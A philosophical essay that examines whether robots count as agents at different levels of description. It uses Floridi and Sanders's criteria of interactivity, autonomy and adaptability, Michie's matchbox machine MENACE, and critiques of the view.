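# Actual and perceived agency in robots: does agency depend on the level of description?

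## What does it mean to be an agent at one level of description and not at another?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is roughly something that acts, such as a person, rather than something that is only acted on, such as a stone. Robots are harder to classify, partly because the same robot can pass a reasonable test of agency under one description and fail it under another.

Suppose a household robot puts a mug in the cupboard over the sink on Monday, and its owner moves the mug to the cupboard by the kettle. The same thing happens on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday, the robot puts the mug in the cupboard by the kettle. The owner concludes that the robot has learned a new way of putting mugs away from the corrections. The robot's programmer can inspect its program, which contains a score for each cupboard and two instructions. The first instruction is to use the cupboard with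 the highest score. The second is to move one point, after each correction, from the cupboard the robot chose to the one the owner chose. By Thursday, the three corrections had lowered the sink cupboard's score from five to two and raised the kettle cupboard's from zero to three, but the instructions had not changed.

Suppose that an agent must be able to change its own rules through experience. The owner has watched the robot do this, while the programmer has watched it follow the same two rules all week. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which one describes it. The owner and the programmer can therefore both be right, and the owner need not have been fooled by an appearance. On this view, the question "Is this robot an agent?" is incomplete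 unless it specifies a level of description.

### Observables, levels and rules

The method behind this claim comes from computer science, and Floridi and Sanders set it out most fully in a companion report, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004). Its smallest unit is the observable, which is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. If two researchers both record a person's height as a number *h*, but one means feet and the other metres, they have the same variable but different observables. An observable need not be something anyone can see or measure, so the score of a cupboard qualifies as well as the position of a mug.

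A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. "Level of description" is the everyday name for the same thing.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate levels of description with a conversation that a newcomer joins halfway through. Anne, a collector, says that the thing has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage and has had a single owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original, the paint is recent and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says that the old engine used too much fuel, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car, though it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane. Anne's observables are those of an owner (security, storage, ownership history), Ben's those of a mechanic (the condition of engine, body and interior), and Carole's those of an insurer (running cost, market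 value, maintenance cost). The three levels share no observables, and the speakers never contradict one another.

Then Delia joins in, a possible buyer who cares about everything that Anne and Ben care about. Her level includes both of theirs, which makes it lower, or more concrete, than either. (The metaphor runs the opposite way from what many people expect: a lower level has more detail, and a higher level leaves more out.)

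A lower level can also split an observable more finely. For a driver, a traffic light's colour has three possible values. For someone building the light, the useful observable is wavelength, a positive number. The colour is red exactly when the wavelength lies between a lower bound λ and an upper bound λ′, and amber and green have their own bounds. Floridi and Sanders require related levels to agree in this way, so that any constraint that holds at the higher level also holds at the lower one. If the driver correctly describes the light as red, the wavelength the builder measures must fall within the range for red.

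The programmer's description of the robot relates to the owner's in the same way. It keeps the mugs and cupboards and adds the scores and instructions, so everything the owner recorded remains true. At both levels, the mug went over the sink on Monday and by the kettle on Thursday. The disagreement is about how to classify the difference between the two days, and the method needs two more terms to address that.

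At a given level, the state of a system consists of the values of its observables at one moment, and a transition rule takes the system from one state to the next. Both depend on which observables the level includes. An observer who records a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator will see the car speed up by itself. If the observer also records the accelerator's position, the same event is a response to the driver. Missing observables can also make events look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching chess while seeing only which column each piece stands in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay put, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only the rows has the same problem, but the whole game can be reconstructed from the two records together.

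At the owner's level, the robot's state is where the mug and the robot are, and the rule that takes a mug from the table to a cupboard had changed by Thursday. At the programmer's level, the state also includes the scores, so the same change is a change of state under a fixed rule.

### Three criteria and thirty seconds of video

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) derives criteria for agency by asking what makes a human being, Alice, an agent. He first describes her as a system in an environment who starts a change there, produces an effect or exerts power. This level of description leaves out too much, because it also fits an earthquake, which hardly counts as an agent. Floridi therefore adds back three criteria.

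A system is an agent at a given level of description if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level. Interactivity means that the system and its environment can act on each other. Autonomy means that the system can change its state other than in direct response to an interaction, so it must have at least two states. Adaptability means that the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so to an observer at the right level, the system seems to learn from experience how to operate.

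These notions are deliberately thin. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with the personal autonomy that interests moral philosophers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) connects personal autonomy with setting one's own goals and reflecting critically on one's values.

Floridi goes through all eight combinations of the conditions at the same level of description to show what each condition contributes. He judges every case only by what an ordinary video camera would record in 30 seconds, which excludes touch, long-term effects and anything the viewer already knows about the object.

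| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| (no example found) | No | No | Yes |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Solar system, closed system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Postbox, mill | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juggernaut (a huge processional vehicle) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Alice is an agent, but some of the other rows are odd. If adaptability means that a system's interactions can change its rules, then a closed system, which has no interactions, should not count as adaptable. It can under the looser wording of the 2004 article, where adaptability is just the ability to change the transition rules. Even then, it is unclear what half a minute of footage of the solar system would reveal about its rules. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a chapter in a collection of critical essays on Floridi's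 philosophy, objects to the use of the three criteria and finds the examples particularly problematic.

A rock is the clearest example of how whether something counts as interactive can depend on the level of description. Floridi and Sanders describe someone looking at a rock with the naked eye, from ten metres away, for ten seconds. At this level, the rock exchanges nothing with its surroundings, so it is not interactive. Over a longer period, however, it erodes, and it absorbs heat from the sun by day and releases it at night. At a level that includes these observables, the same rock is correctly described as interactive. This does not make it an agent, since interactivity is only one of three conditions for agency, but it does show that the length of the observation is part of the level of description.

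At a level of description that leaves out gravity and air resistance, their swinging pendulum is autonomous but neither adaptive nor interactive. They write that it becomes adaptive when air resistance is included, and interactive when the whistling sound it makes in the air is included too. They do not draw the conclusion, and may not have wanted it, but a pendulum that meets all three criteria at one level is an agent at that level. Adding detail removed the mug robot's agency, yet here it makes a pendulum an agent. The mistake seems most likely to lie in the claim that air resistance makes the pendulum adaptive. Air resistance makes the swings smaller, which can equally be treated as a change of state under a constant law of motion. The three criteria alone do not determine what belongs to the state and what belongs to the rule.

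A related worry is that the three conditions are too broad, even when everyone applies them carefully. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles satisfy all three, although a tentacle is not an agent in the way the octopus is. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a tentacle is an agent at a level of description that leaves out the rest of the animal. Whether this reply answers the objection or concedes it depends on what one wants to use the word "agent" for.

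### Why not one definition for every level?

Floridi thinks it is misguided to respond to counterexamples by searching for a better definition of agency, as philosophers usually would. Every definition, whether of agency or anything else, depends on a level of description. Some levels are so dominant that people stop noticing them. Everyone now accepts that whales are mammals, for example, because everyone defers to the same way of classifying animals on such questions. No level dominates for agency, intelligence or life, and attempts to define agency keep failing because each one presupposes a level that its critics do not share.

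Instead of a definition, Floridi offers what he calls an effective characterisation, in which one explicitly chooses a level of description and then states the conditions that apply at it. He follows Alan Turing, who in 1950 set aside the question of what thinking is. Turing fixed a setting, a conversation by teleprinter, and asked whether an interrogator could tell the machine from a person. Changing the setting changes the test, as happened in the Loebner competition, where a panel of judges converses with the programs in real time.

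In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung handles the difficulty of defining agency differently, by giving each system a profile. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, and its abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. The mug robot would then be an agent to a small degree in some respects, and its owner and programmer would not have to reach opposite verdicts. A defender of levels would answer that somebody still has to decide what to observe before scoring the robot for goal-directedness. That seems correct, but it also means that the two approaches can be combined by drawing up a profile at a stated level.

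Floridi and Sanders hold that several descriptions of one system can be correct together without being equally good, a position they call pluralism without relativism. On their view, judging agency relative to a set of observables does not let anyone make anything an agent by choosing suitable ones. One can compare levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they exploit the same data, and how well they serve the explanations and predictions someone needs. In their example, a level with observables for sweetness, acidity and bouquet is right for judging a wine but useless for ordering it, which requires maker, vintage, supplier and price. They therefore advise against asking which level is right in absolute terms.

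Ranking descriptions by purpose also means that the programmer's description isn't better than the owner's just because it contains more information. Floridi, in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, accepts that a lower level yields a model with more information, but if information were all that counted, a description of the robot's individual atoms would be better than both. The owner wants to know how to get mugs into the right cupboard, and for that purpose "correct it a few times and it will change" is a good model. Somebody who wants to find out why the robot needed three corrections and not one has to read the scores. The designer's view can also be the right one for assigning responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts it with a user's view and relies on it to argue that the designer of some artificial agents bears full responsibility for them.

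The crude form of the relativism charge therefore fails. But the ranking works only given a purpose, and people often ask whether a robot is an agent without having one in mind. In such cases Floridi sometimes appeals to "natural" levels, such as those at which software that learns a user's voice is an agent. *Levels of abstraction and morality* holds that no level is natural, and it is hard to see what would make one set of observables natural apart from somebody's interests. If no level is natural, anyone who calls the mug robot an agent needs to explain what purpose the description serves.

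### Actual and perceived agency

The three criteria are also meant to leave out some things people associate with the word "agent". Agency does not require consciousness. Formosa and colleagues, whose account of agency is more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's, still grant it to bacteria that swim towards food. Agency is also different from moral agency, since a bear that steals food from campers acts purposefully but, on the usual view, does no moral wrong. Floridi and Sanders treat responsibility as separate too, since they hold that an artificial agent can be a source of good or evil without being a fit target for praise or blame.

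The owner and the programmer would probably distinguish between perceived and actual agency. Perceived agency, in the ordinary sense, is the agency people attribute to a thing, while actual agency is what it has whether or not anyone attributes it. People can perceive agency where there is none and miss it where it exists. Formosa and colleagues rely on this distinction when they call the goal-directedness of present machine-learning systems more apparent than real.

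The contrast between actual and perceived agency does not map neatly onto levels of description. Suppose a technician had steered the mug robot by remote control all week. We would ordinarily say the owner was mistaken to believe that the robot was learning. But the observables at the owner's level do not include the technician, and the robot still meets all three criteria at that level. Floridi and Sanders can say that a lower level would serve better for most purposes, but they cannot say that the robot only seemed to be an agent at the owner's level. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams applied the method to robots in 2021. Floridi and Sanders's own test case was a simpler machine, made of matchboxes and beads, that learns to play noughts and crosses. Their argument about reading the code has to hold for that machine.

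## How can reading the code make a learning machine stop being an agent?

The matchbox machine is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. The British computer scientist Donald Michie built it in 1961, when he had no computer available. It plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), always moves first, and improves with practice. Anyone can open the boxes and count the beads, so MENACE is a good test of the claim that a machine can be an agent for someone who watches it play but not for someone who knows how it works.

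### How the matchboxes learn

Each matchbox stands for one position the machine can face on its turn. Michie counts 287 such positions in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, treating rotations and mirror images of a board as the same position. Modern copies have 304 boxes. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square the machine could take. The box for the empty board needs only three colours, because all four corners are equivalent and so are all four sides. White means a corner, lilac the middle of a side and gold the centre.

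To get a move, the operator takes out the box that matches the board, shakes it and tilts it forwards. The beads run down to a V-shaped partition, and the first to arrive determines the move. After each reply from the opponent, the operator does the same with the box for the new position, until the game ends. The operator then updates every box used in the game. After a defeat, the operator leaves out the bead that determined the move. After a draw, the operator puts it back with one extra bead of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra.

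The opening box starts with four beads in each of three colours, so the chance of a corner opening is 4/12 (33%). Suppose a white bead, which stands for a corner, comes out. If MENACE loses the game, that bead is removed and the chance of a corner opening next time falls to 3/11 (27%). A draw raises it to 5/13 (38%), and a win to 7/15 (47%). A loss with white also raises the chances of lilac and gold, the openings MENACE did not try, from 4/12 to 4/11 each.

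Michie put fewer beads in the boxes for later positions: three of each colour for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. Losing a bead therefore has a larger effect near the end of the game, when the latest choice probably contributes more to the result. If a box has three possible moves and one bead for each, a single defeat cuts the chance of the chosen move from 1/3 to zero. The move never comes back, because the operator adds beads only in colours drawn from the box. An opening move disappears only after at least four defeats.

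In its first tournament, against Michie himself, MENACE stopped using every opening except the corner within about 15 games. After about 20, it was drawing consistently, which is the best possible result against a perfect opponent. Michie also ran a modified version as a program on a Pegasus 2 computer, at about a game a second. When it learned against random play, neither of two runs reached a faultless standard. Michie attributed this to rewards and punishments that were too strong, so that the program "jumped to premature conclusions".

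### One machine at three levels

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* uses MENACE to explain how a change of state differs from a change of rule. Floridi and Sanders describe the machine at three levels.

At the single-game level, an observer records the board at each turn and the result of one game. MENACE is interactive here, because it takes the opponent's move as input and gives its own as output. It is also counted as autonomous, since nothing the observer can see determines its next move. It is not adaptable, though, because one game gives no evidence about how MENACE chooses its moves, and the observer has no other games for comparison.

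At the tournament level, the observer watches a long sequence of games and can use ordinary statistics to detect a change in play. Suppose MENACE opens in a corner in about a third of the early games and in nearly all the later ones. Its rule for choosing a first move must have changed, and the games it played caused the change. At this level, MENACE meets all three criteria, so it is an agent.

At the system level, the observer also has the boxes, the beads and the manual for working them. On Floridi and Sanders's account, MENACE is still interactive and autonomous at this level, but it is no longer adaptable, so it is not an agent. The apparently new rule is the old one, "draw a bead at random from the matching box", applied to a box with different beads in it.

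As with the pendulum, a more detailed description can add agency or remove it. MENACE became an agent when the description included more games, and stopped being one when it also included the beads and the manual.

### One fixed rule for everything

The argument has a general form. Let θ stand for the machine's parameters, the stored numbers that learning changes. In MENACE, θ(*s*, *a*) is the number of beads for move *a* in the box for position *s*. The machine acts by the rule

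chance of playing *a* in *s* = θ(*s*, *a*) ÷ (total number of beads in the box for *s*).

A second rule, U, updates the parameters after each game:

new θ = U(θ, *h*, *r*),

where *h* is the list of positions and moves in the game and *r* is the result. For MENACE, U adds −1, +1 or +3 to θ(*s*, *a*) for every position and move on the list, and leaves all other counts alone.

An observer who cannot see θ will find no single rule that leads from the board to the move. On an empty board, the chance of a corner was 4/12 before the first game and 3/11 after a defeat. An observer who can see θ can count it as part of the state, along with the board and the list of moves so far. A single rule, F, then describes both play and learning. During a game, F draws a bead in the proportions that θ gives. At the end of a game, F replaces θ with U(θ, *h*, *r*). F stays the same however many games the machine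 plays, and only the state changes.

For the mug robot, θ is the list of cupboard scores, and for a neural network it is the weights. The same step works for anything that changes according to a rule, so one may wonder whether people would pass the test.

Eleven years before MENACE, Turing (1950) noticed the same puzzle. The rules of a machine should describe how it will react whatever its history, so how can a learning machine's rules change? He granted that in this sense they never do. The rules that learning changes are less ambitious, he wrote, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He did not explain the parallel, but he presumably meant that Congress passes and repeals laws under a procedure that stays the same. F is like the procedure, and the rule for choosing moves is like the laws in force. Turing did not conclude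 from the machine's fixed rules that it never learns.

Turing's account and Floridi and Sanders's fit the same facts but apply the word "adaptable" to different rules. If it applies to the rule for choosing moves, MENACE adapts at the system level too, where an observer can follow the process bead by bead. If it applies to F, MENACE never adapts, and it appears to do so at the tournament level only because the description leaves out the beads. Floridi and Sanders need the second reading to get their verdict at the system level. Yet they say in a note to their own definition that adaptability may follow from the other two conditions when a system stores its transition rules as part of its internal state and an observer can discern them at the chosen level. MENACE's bead counts look like this kind of stored rule, which supports the first reading.

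They could reply that once the bead counts are observables, they are part of the state, so a change in them cannot be a change of rule. This is consistent, but it makes adaptability a strange property, because it would depend partly on what the description leaves out. A machine would be adaptable at a level only if some feature that shapes its behaviour and changes with experience were absent from that level. If a description included all the parameters, the machine could never count as adaptable at that level, however well it learned.

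The observer also has to see all the parameters, as a later version of Michie's program shows. Michie thought that a draw should count as a success for a player that usually loses and as a failure for one that usually wins. The revised program therefore keeps a running average, μ, of past results, scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a defeat as −1. It stores the chance of each move as odds, and after a draw it multiplies the odds of the moves it played by M to the power −μ, where M is a fixed number for each stage of the game. If M were 4, a draw would double the odds when μ was −½ and halve them when μ was +½. If μ went from negative to positive, someone who could see the odds but not μ would find that draws used to strengthen a move and now weaken it, and would conclude that the program had changed how it learns. Someone who could also see μ would find that the program had followed the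 same rule throughout.

In recent work on reinforcement learning, the kind of learning by reward and punishment that MENACE uses, whether an agent keeps learning similarly depends on how it is described. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines what it means for an agent never to stop learning. ("Agent" in this field means whatever chooses the actions.) The definition starts from a basis, a set of baseline behaviours. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) gives the examples of a finite set of unchanging policies and a neural network with fixed weights. A learning rule selects one behaviour from the basis for each possible history. An agent that eventually settles on one behaviour for good has stopped learning, while a continual learner keeps switching for ever. The same agent can therefore count as a continual learner or not, depending on the basis chosen.

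For MENACE, the basis could contain every way of playing that some fixed filling of the boxes would produce. MENACE then keeps switching between them for as long as its games keep changing the chances of its moves. If the basis instead contains the whole machine, including its update rule, as a single behaviour, MENACE has kept to one behaviour from the start and is not a continual learner. Continual learning is a stricter condition than adaptability, since a machine that learned for a week and then stopped would still have adapted. But both verdicts flip because the description now treats the learning as part of something fixed. In the reinforcement-learning version, the verdict doesn't depend on what anyone can see or has read.

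### Knowing the rule, seeing the beads, predicting the move

Floridi and Sanders write that learning software turns out not to be adaptive once someone reveals its code. But "revealing the code" could mean giving an observer the update rule, the current parameters or the ability to predict what the machine will do. An observer of MENACE can have one of these without another, and Floridi and Sanders's argument requires only that the observer know the current parameters.

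Suppose a visitor has read the manual but cannot see inside the boxes. She knows that a defeat removes a bead. If she also knows what the boxes held at the start and has watched every game, she can work out what they hold now, because the update rule U is deterministic. If she arrives halfway through the tournament, she cannot work this out. MENACE's openings change over the following games, and nothing in her description of its current state explains the change. By Floridi and Sanders's criterion, the machine is still adaptable at her level of description, even though she knows the update rule.

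A second visitor has never seen the manual but can look into the boxes before every move. He may not know why a white bead has disappeared since yesterday, but he can tell that the moves follow the proportions of beads in the box. So the rule for getting from the board and the beads to a move looks fixed to him, and only the state seems to change. This agrees with Floridi and Sanders's explanation that the tournament and system levels differ because the bead frequencies are observable only at the system level. To remove adaptability in their sense, an observer therefore needs a running record of the beads, which the manual does not provide.

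Predictability is separate from agency, because MENACE can be easier to predict at a level where it is an agent than at a level where it isn't. After a hundred games, an opponent who knows nothing about the boxes may be able to predict MENACE's opening almost every time. Turing likewise expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. By contrast, someone who knows the manual by heart and has just counted the 12 beads in the opening box has only a one in three chance of guessing the first move.

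Floridi and Sanders call the change in MENACE's boxes a deterministic update at the system level, but they say that the choice of move remains probabilistic. The operator still shakes the box, and a box with three white beads out of 11 still gives white 27% of the time, so determinism does not explain why MENACE stops being an agent at this level either.

Two variations on the machine confirm that randomness makes no difference to adaptability. In one, the operator always plays the most plentiful colour and settles ties in a fixed order, so nothing is random, much as the mug robot always uses the cupboard with the highest score. Someone watching the tournament would still see MENACE abandon openings that lose, while someone watching the beads would still see a single fixed rule. In the other variation, the operator tosses a coin after each defeat to decide whether to remove the bead. The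 update is now random, but the rule "toss a coin, then remove the bead if it lands heads" never changes. In both cases MENACE is still adaptable at the tournament level but not at the system level.

Randomness may matter more for autonomy. Floridi and Sanders don't explain why MENACE stays autonomous at the system level. The most likely reason is that the opponent's move and the contents of the box don't determine which bead comes out. If the operator always played the most common colour in the box, each move after the first would be a direct response to the opponent's, and it would be less clear that the machine ever changed its state by itself. Turing recommended a random element in learning machines for a more practical reason. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and a systematic search may first have to work through a huge block of possibilities with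 no solutions.

### An email filter, a thermostat and a coat of paint

Floridi and Sanders apply the same reasoning to more practical devices, such as an email filter that learns which messages its user does not want. The filter is an agent at a level that includes the incoming and filtered mail but not the algorithm. This is very close to MENACE at the tournament level, and the same qualification applies. A user who read the algorithm but not the numbers it had stored about her mail would still see it treat similar messages differently from one month to the next.

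Their hospital thermostat monitors the patients' condition and the room temperature, and controls the heater. With these observables, it is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. They also consider an observer who sees only the device's colour. If the device changes colour in response to unseen surroundings, it appears to change by itself and counts as autonomous. Once the description includes the surroundings as inputs, the device becomes interactive and is no longer autonomous. As with MENACE, adding detail removes a condition for agency, though a different one. A futuristic thermostat that was autonomous and could also regulate its own operating criteria would be an agent.

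SmartPaint is a coating that helps engineers tell when a structure needs maintenance. Its electrical properties change when the structure vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. If one observes only the electrical properties, the paint is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If one adds data on the structure, Floridi and Sanders count the paint as an agent. If one also adds a model of how the paint works, the data directly determine the electrical changes, and the paint is no longer an agent.

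The sequence resembles MENACE's, but it is hard to see why the paint should be an agent at the middle level. They call it one because it adapts its state to the data. But their own definition of adaptability requires a change of rule, and nothing in the example suggests that the paint comes to respond differently to the same vibration. Their treatment of the thermostat also implies that the paint should have lost its autonomy when the vibrations were added as inputs. SmartPaint is better described as something that reacts. MENACE and the email filter support the argument much better, because experience changes how they respond to the same input.

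### Open and closed code

Floridi and Sanders think that the way people use software has made the higher level more important. Users of early software could read the code and inspect the program's entire state, so the system level, which Floridi and Sanders call the "open source" view, suited them. Most users of later software click on an icon or download an app, and the supplier keeps the code from them. Floridi and Sanders argue that the appropriate level for such software is the commercial view, which conceals the code, and that a program that learns is an agent at that level. They add that the moral accountability of artificial agents became a critical issue only when people began to download programs they could run but not inspect.

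This fairly describes how most people encounter software, but it is a poor way to decide which programs are agents. Suppose a company publishes the code of its email filter on Monday and withdraws it on Tuesday, without changing the program. If agency depended on whether users had access to the code, the filter would stop being an agent on Monday and become one again on Tuesday. By the reasoning about the taped boxes, publishing the code would not be enough to stop the filter from being an agent, because the numbers stored for each user's mail would still be hidden.

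A better answer, using the method of levels, is that someone who has read the code can still leave it out of a description. Michie knew what every bead in MENACE was for, and could still describe the machine by its boards and results over a run of games. At this tournament level MENACE is adaptable for Michie as much as for a stranger, and he introduced it in his paper as a "trial-and-error device which learns". Reading the code, or in MENACE's case counting the beads, does not change the verdict at that level. It only allows a second description, in which the learning counts as a change of state.

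## Does the argument also show that people are not agents?

People can be described in the second way too. Suppose a lodger moves into the house with the mug robot. She puts a mug over the sink on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the owner moves it each time, and on Thursday she puts it by the kettle. We would say she has learned where the mugs go. But her brain also changed during the week, and in a sufficiently detailed description that could be a change of state under fixed laws. If this is enough to show that the robot is not adaptable, the lodger is not adaptable either.

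The objection applies the argument about the matchboxes to a person. For the lodger, θ could be the strengths of the connections between her nerve cells, and U the law by which experience changes them. The combined rule, F, is then the same on Thursday as on Monday. At this level, she is not adaptable by the standard that Floridi and Sanders apply to MENACE, and therefore not an agent.

Nobody knows U for a human brain, but the objection only requires that such a law exists. It doesn't require determinism. Randomness did not make MENACE adaptable at the system level, so chance events in the lodger's brain would not make her adaptable at that level either.

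The objection doesn't depend on her having a brain. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, where a history is everything the agent has done and observed. The lodger's function gives a high probability to the cupboard over the sink when the history contains no corrections, and to the one by the kettle when it contains three. The function doesn't change when she learns, because her whole past is already among its inputs. An immaterial soul that learned from experience would also have such a function, as long as its choices had definite probabilities. It is hard to imagine what would count as a change in such a rule. The rule is fixed by definition, so we learn very little about the lodger from the fact that it is fixed.

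Floridi and Sanders can accept most of this. They always judge agency relative to a level of description, so the lodger can be an agent at one level and not at another without contradiction. The objection is more of a problem for anyone who argues from the detailed level that robots lack something people have.

### Is the manual separate from the beads?

The line between program and data is partly a convention, which weakens the reply that a robot has a program and a person does not. MENACE's program is a written manual, which play never changes. According to the manual, the operator adds three beads after a win. Michie could instead have written "3" on a card, kept the card in a spare matchbox and changed the manual to "add the number of beads shown on the card". That would have moved the number from the program to the data without changing any game.

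The line can also be moved the other way. The operator could throw away the beads and print a new page of the manual after each game. The page for the empty board would list the current chance of each opening. This MENACE would have a different manual after every game but play exactly as the original does. If adaptability required a change in the written program, only the printed version would be adaptable.

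One can always treat a program that changes as data for a procedure that stays the same. Someone who replies that the real program is the unchanging procedure for printing the pages is treating the pages as data in this way. The reply would apply equally to a robot that rewrote its own code. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and one program can rewrite another. The robot would still run on a processor with a fixed set of instructions, and one could count its code as part of the processor's state.

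*A General Theory of Intelligence* deals with this by distinguishing two levels of rules. An adaptive system does not follow an algorithm for solving a problem, because it may solve the same problem differently at different times. Its designer still writes algorithms, but they work at a higher "meta-level". The mug robot, for example, has a fixed algorithm for turning corrections into scores, but none for matching a mug to a cupboard. On this account, a system can be adaptive even if someone designed every detail of it.

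Control engineers, who build devices that steer machines and industrial processes, made a similar division. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article from the late 1960s, divides an adaptive controller into two parts. The lower part carries out a control policy, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the upper part selects that policy from a set. But one can often break a policy down into simpler ones. A relay controller, for example, pushes equally hard whether the error is large or small. Compared with a controller that pushes in proportion to the error, it seems to select a new proportion for each size of error, so some engineers called it "passively adaptive". If the set of basic policies includes relays, however, the same device never changes its policy.

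The article treats this arbitrariness as useful to designers, who can use today's adaptive controllers as the basic policies of future ones. Lecture notes for Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* similarly describe only "a very fine line" between a change in a system's mechanism and a change that comes from its own dynamics.

Some facts about MENACE are not a matter of convention, though. Its later play depends on earlier results in the same way whether it uses beads or printed pages. In both versions, a win makes it more likely to repeat the moves that led to it.

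### Can stored rules change?

Floridi and Sanders make two statements about stored rules that are difficult to reconcile. They note that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria when an observer can see the stored rules. They also conclude from MENACE that a program is not adaptive if observation shows that its transition rule is a consequence of its state. MENACE's bead counts fit both descriptions, so MENACE may be adaptive according to the first statement but is not according to the second.

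The word "may" in the note could reconcile them, because it allows for systems that have visible stored rules but aren't adaptable, and MENACE could be one. A simpler explanation for the word is that interactivity and autonomy guarantee that a system's state changes, but not that its stored rules do. A chess computer with its rules of play in memory might change only its record of the board. On this reading, a system is adaptable when interactions change its stored rules, as they do in MENACE, where every defeat removes beads. According to the note, MENACE would therefore be adaptable at the system level, which makes the conflict worse.

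Perhaps the note is about systems that store an actual rule, whereas MENACE stores only numbers that a rule uses. Then the version with printed pages would be adaptable and the version with beads would not. But the two play identically, and anyone could convert one into the other between games, so the distinction can't matter much.

A third possibility is that the note describes an observer who can see the current rule but not how experience changes it. This would separate the cases, because an observer at the system level has the manual as well as the beads. But Floridi and Sanders's own explanation depends on seeing the beads, which an observer can do without the manual.

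The only way to reconcile the two statements is to amend the definition in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, which does not specify a particular transition rule. If one specifies the rule, both statements can be true, because the note then applies to MENACE's rule for choosing moves and the lesson applies to F. But after this amendment, it no longer follows that MENACE is not an agent at the system level, unless somebody also explains why agency should require adaptability with respect to F.

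Richard Lucas's chapter *Levels of abstraction and morality* tabulates how the three criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are related, in order to suggest where the account needs strengthening. Lucas concludes that the account is too artificial and too simple to capture morality. Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, the collection that contains the chapter, reports Floridi's view that the chapter rests on serious misunderstandings and is beyond repair. Demir still values it for making readers look again at Floridi and Sanders's arguments. Lucas's conclusion about morality would need much more support than a problem with adaptability. But Floridi could not dismiss the problem of stored rules as a critic's misunderstanding, because it arises from two of his own statements.

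### Is a level without agents useless?

In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) adopt the three criteria and hold that most current robots are not agents at the developer's level, because their learning only updates the robot's state by the fixed rules of its code. They extend this to deep neural networks. Nobody fully understands how a network's state produces its behaviour, but they think this makes the network hard to interpret rather than adaptable. They accept that humans are adaptable, but concede that if all human behaviour comes from physical and chemical reactions in the brain, there is a physical level at which humans aren't agents. They reply that a level which rules out all agency in the universe is not useful for discussing agency in human-robot interaction.

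The principle is reasonable because a classification that puts everything in one class does not help to sort things, and Floridi and Sanders already rank levels by how well they serve a purpose. The reply also does not rely on calling the physical level unnatural, which would be hard to defend if Lucas is right that no level is natural.

The comparison between robots and people is less convincing. Jackson and Williams describe the robot by its algorithms but the person by her molecules. Yet they point out that the developer's level is not physical, since it covers the algorithms but not the hardware that runs them. The matching description of the lodger would leave out her molecules and cover how corrections change what she does. If a neuroscientist worked out the rule for these changes, the lodger would stop being adaptable at this level, just as the robot did. Jackson and Williams would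 then have to reject this level for both or accept its result for both.

For some purposes, their own test counts against the developer's level. An engineer might want to know whether the mug robot is more of an agent than a factory arm that repeats one movement. At the developer's level, neither is an agent, and nor is any learning machine that somebody could program. Jackson and Williams see no theoretical reason why future machines could not be as adaptable as humans. But it is unclear how a machine could ever show this at the developer's level, because its designers would have written its code, and whatever it learned would change the data that code works on.

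Their better defence is that they choose levels by what people are likely to know about a robot. Developers read robots' code, but nobody reads the connection strengths in a lodger's brain. This is a good practical reason to discuss the two at different levels. However, the difference is a fact about observers, and it would disappear if neuroscience advanced far enough. It can't show that the lodger is adaptable in a way that the robot is not.

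Jackson and Williams also say openly that the right level for moral agency must fit the general consensus that humans are moral agents. Starting from a clear case is a normal way to fix a concept. The maker of a thermometer might mark zero where the mercury stands in melting ice, but nobody could then use that thermometer to discover that ice melts at zero. Similarly, if the level was chosen partly because humans count as agents at it, it is not independent evidence that humans are agents. So the principle about useless levels is sound, but Jackson and Williams exempt humans from the developer's level by choice.

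*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* draws a narrower contrast, between a human and an artificial agent whose controlling table cannot change. This contrast avoids the problem because it concerns whether experience changes how a system works, not whether somebody can describe the change.

### Adaptive with respect to what?

In *On the Definition of Adaptivity* (1963), Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so one should ask what a system is adaptive to, not whether it is adaptive. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, quote Zadeh to support a wider claim, that all of agency depends on prior choices of this kind. Their example is a fixed policy that assigns an action to every situation. The policy adapts whenever the situation changes if any change in output counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if adaptation requires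 responding differently to the same situation. Jackson and Williams use a standard similar to the first when they say that, at a certain level, setting a thermostat to a new temperature could count as adaptability.

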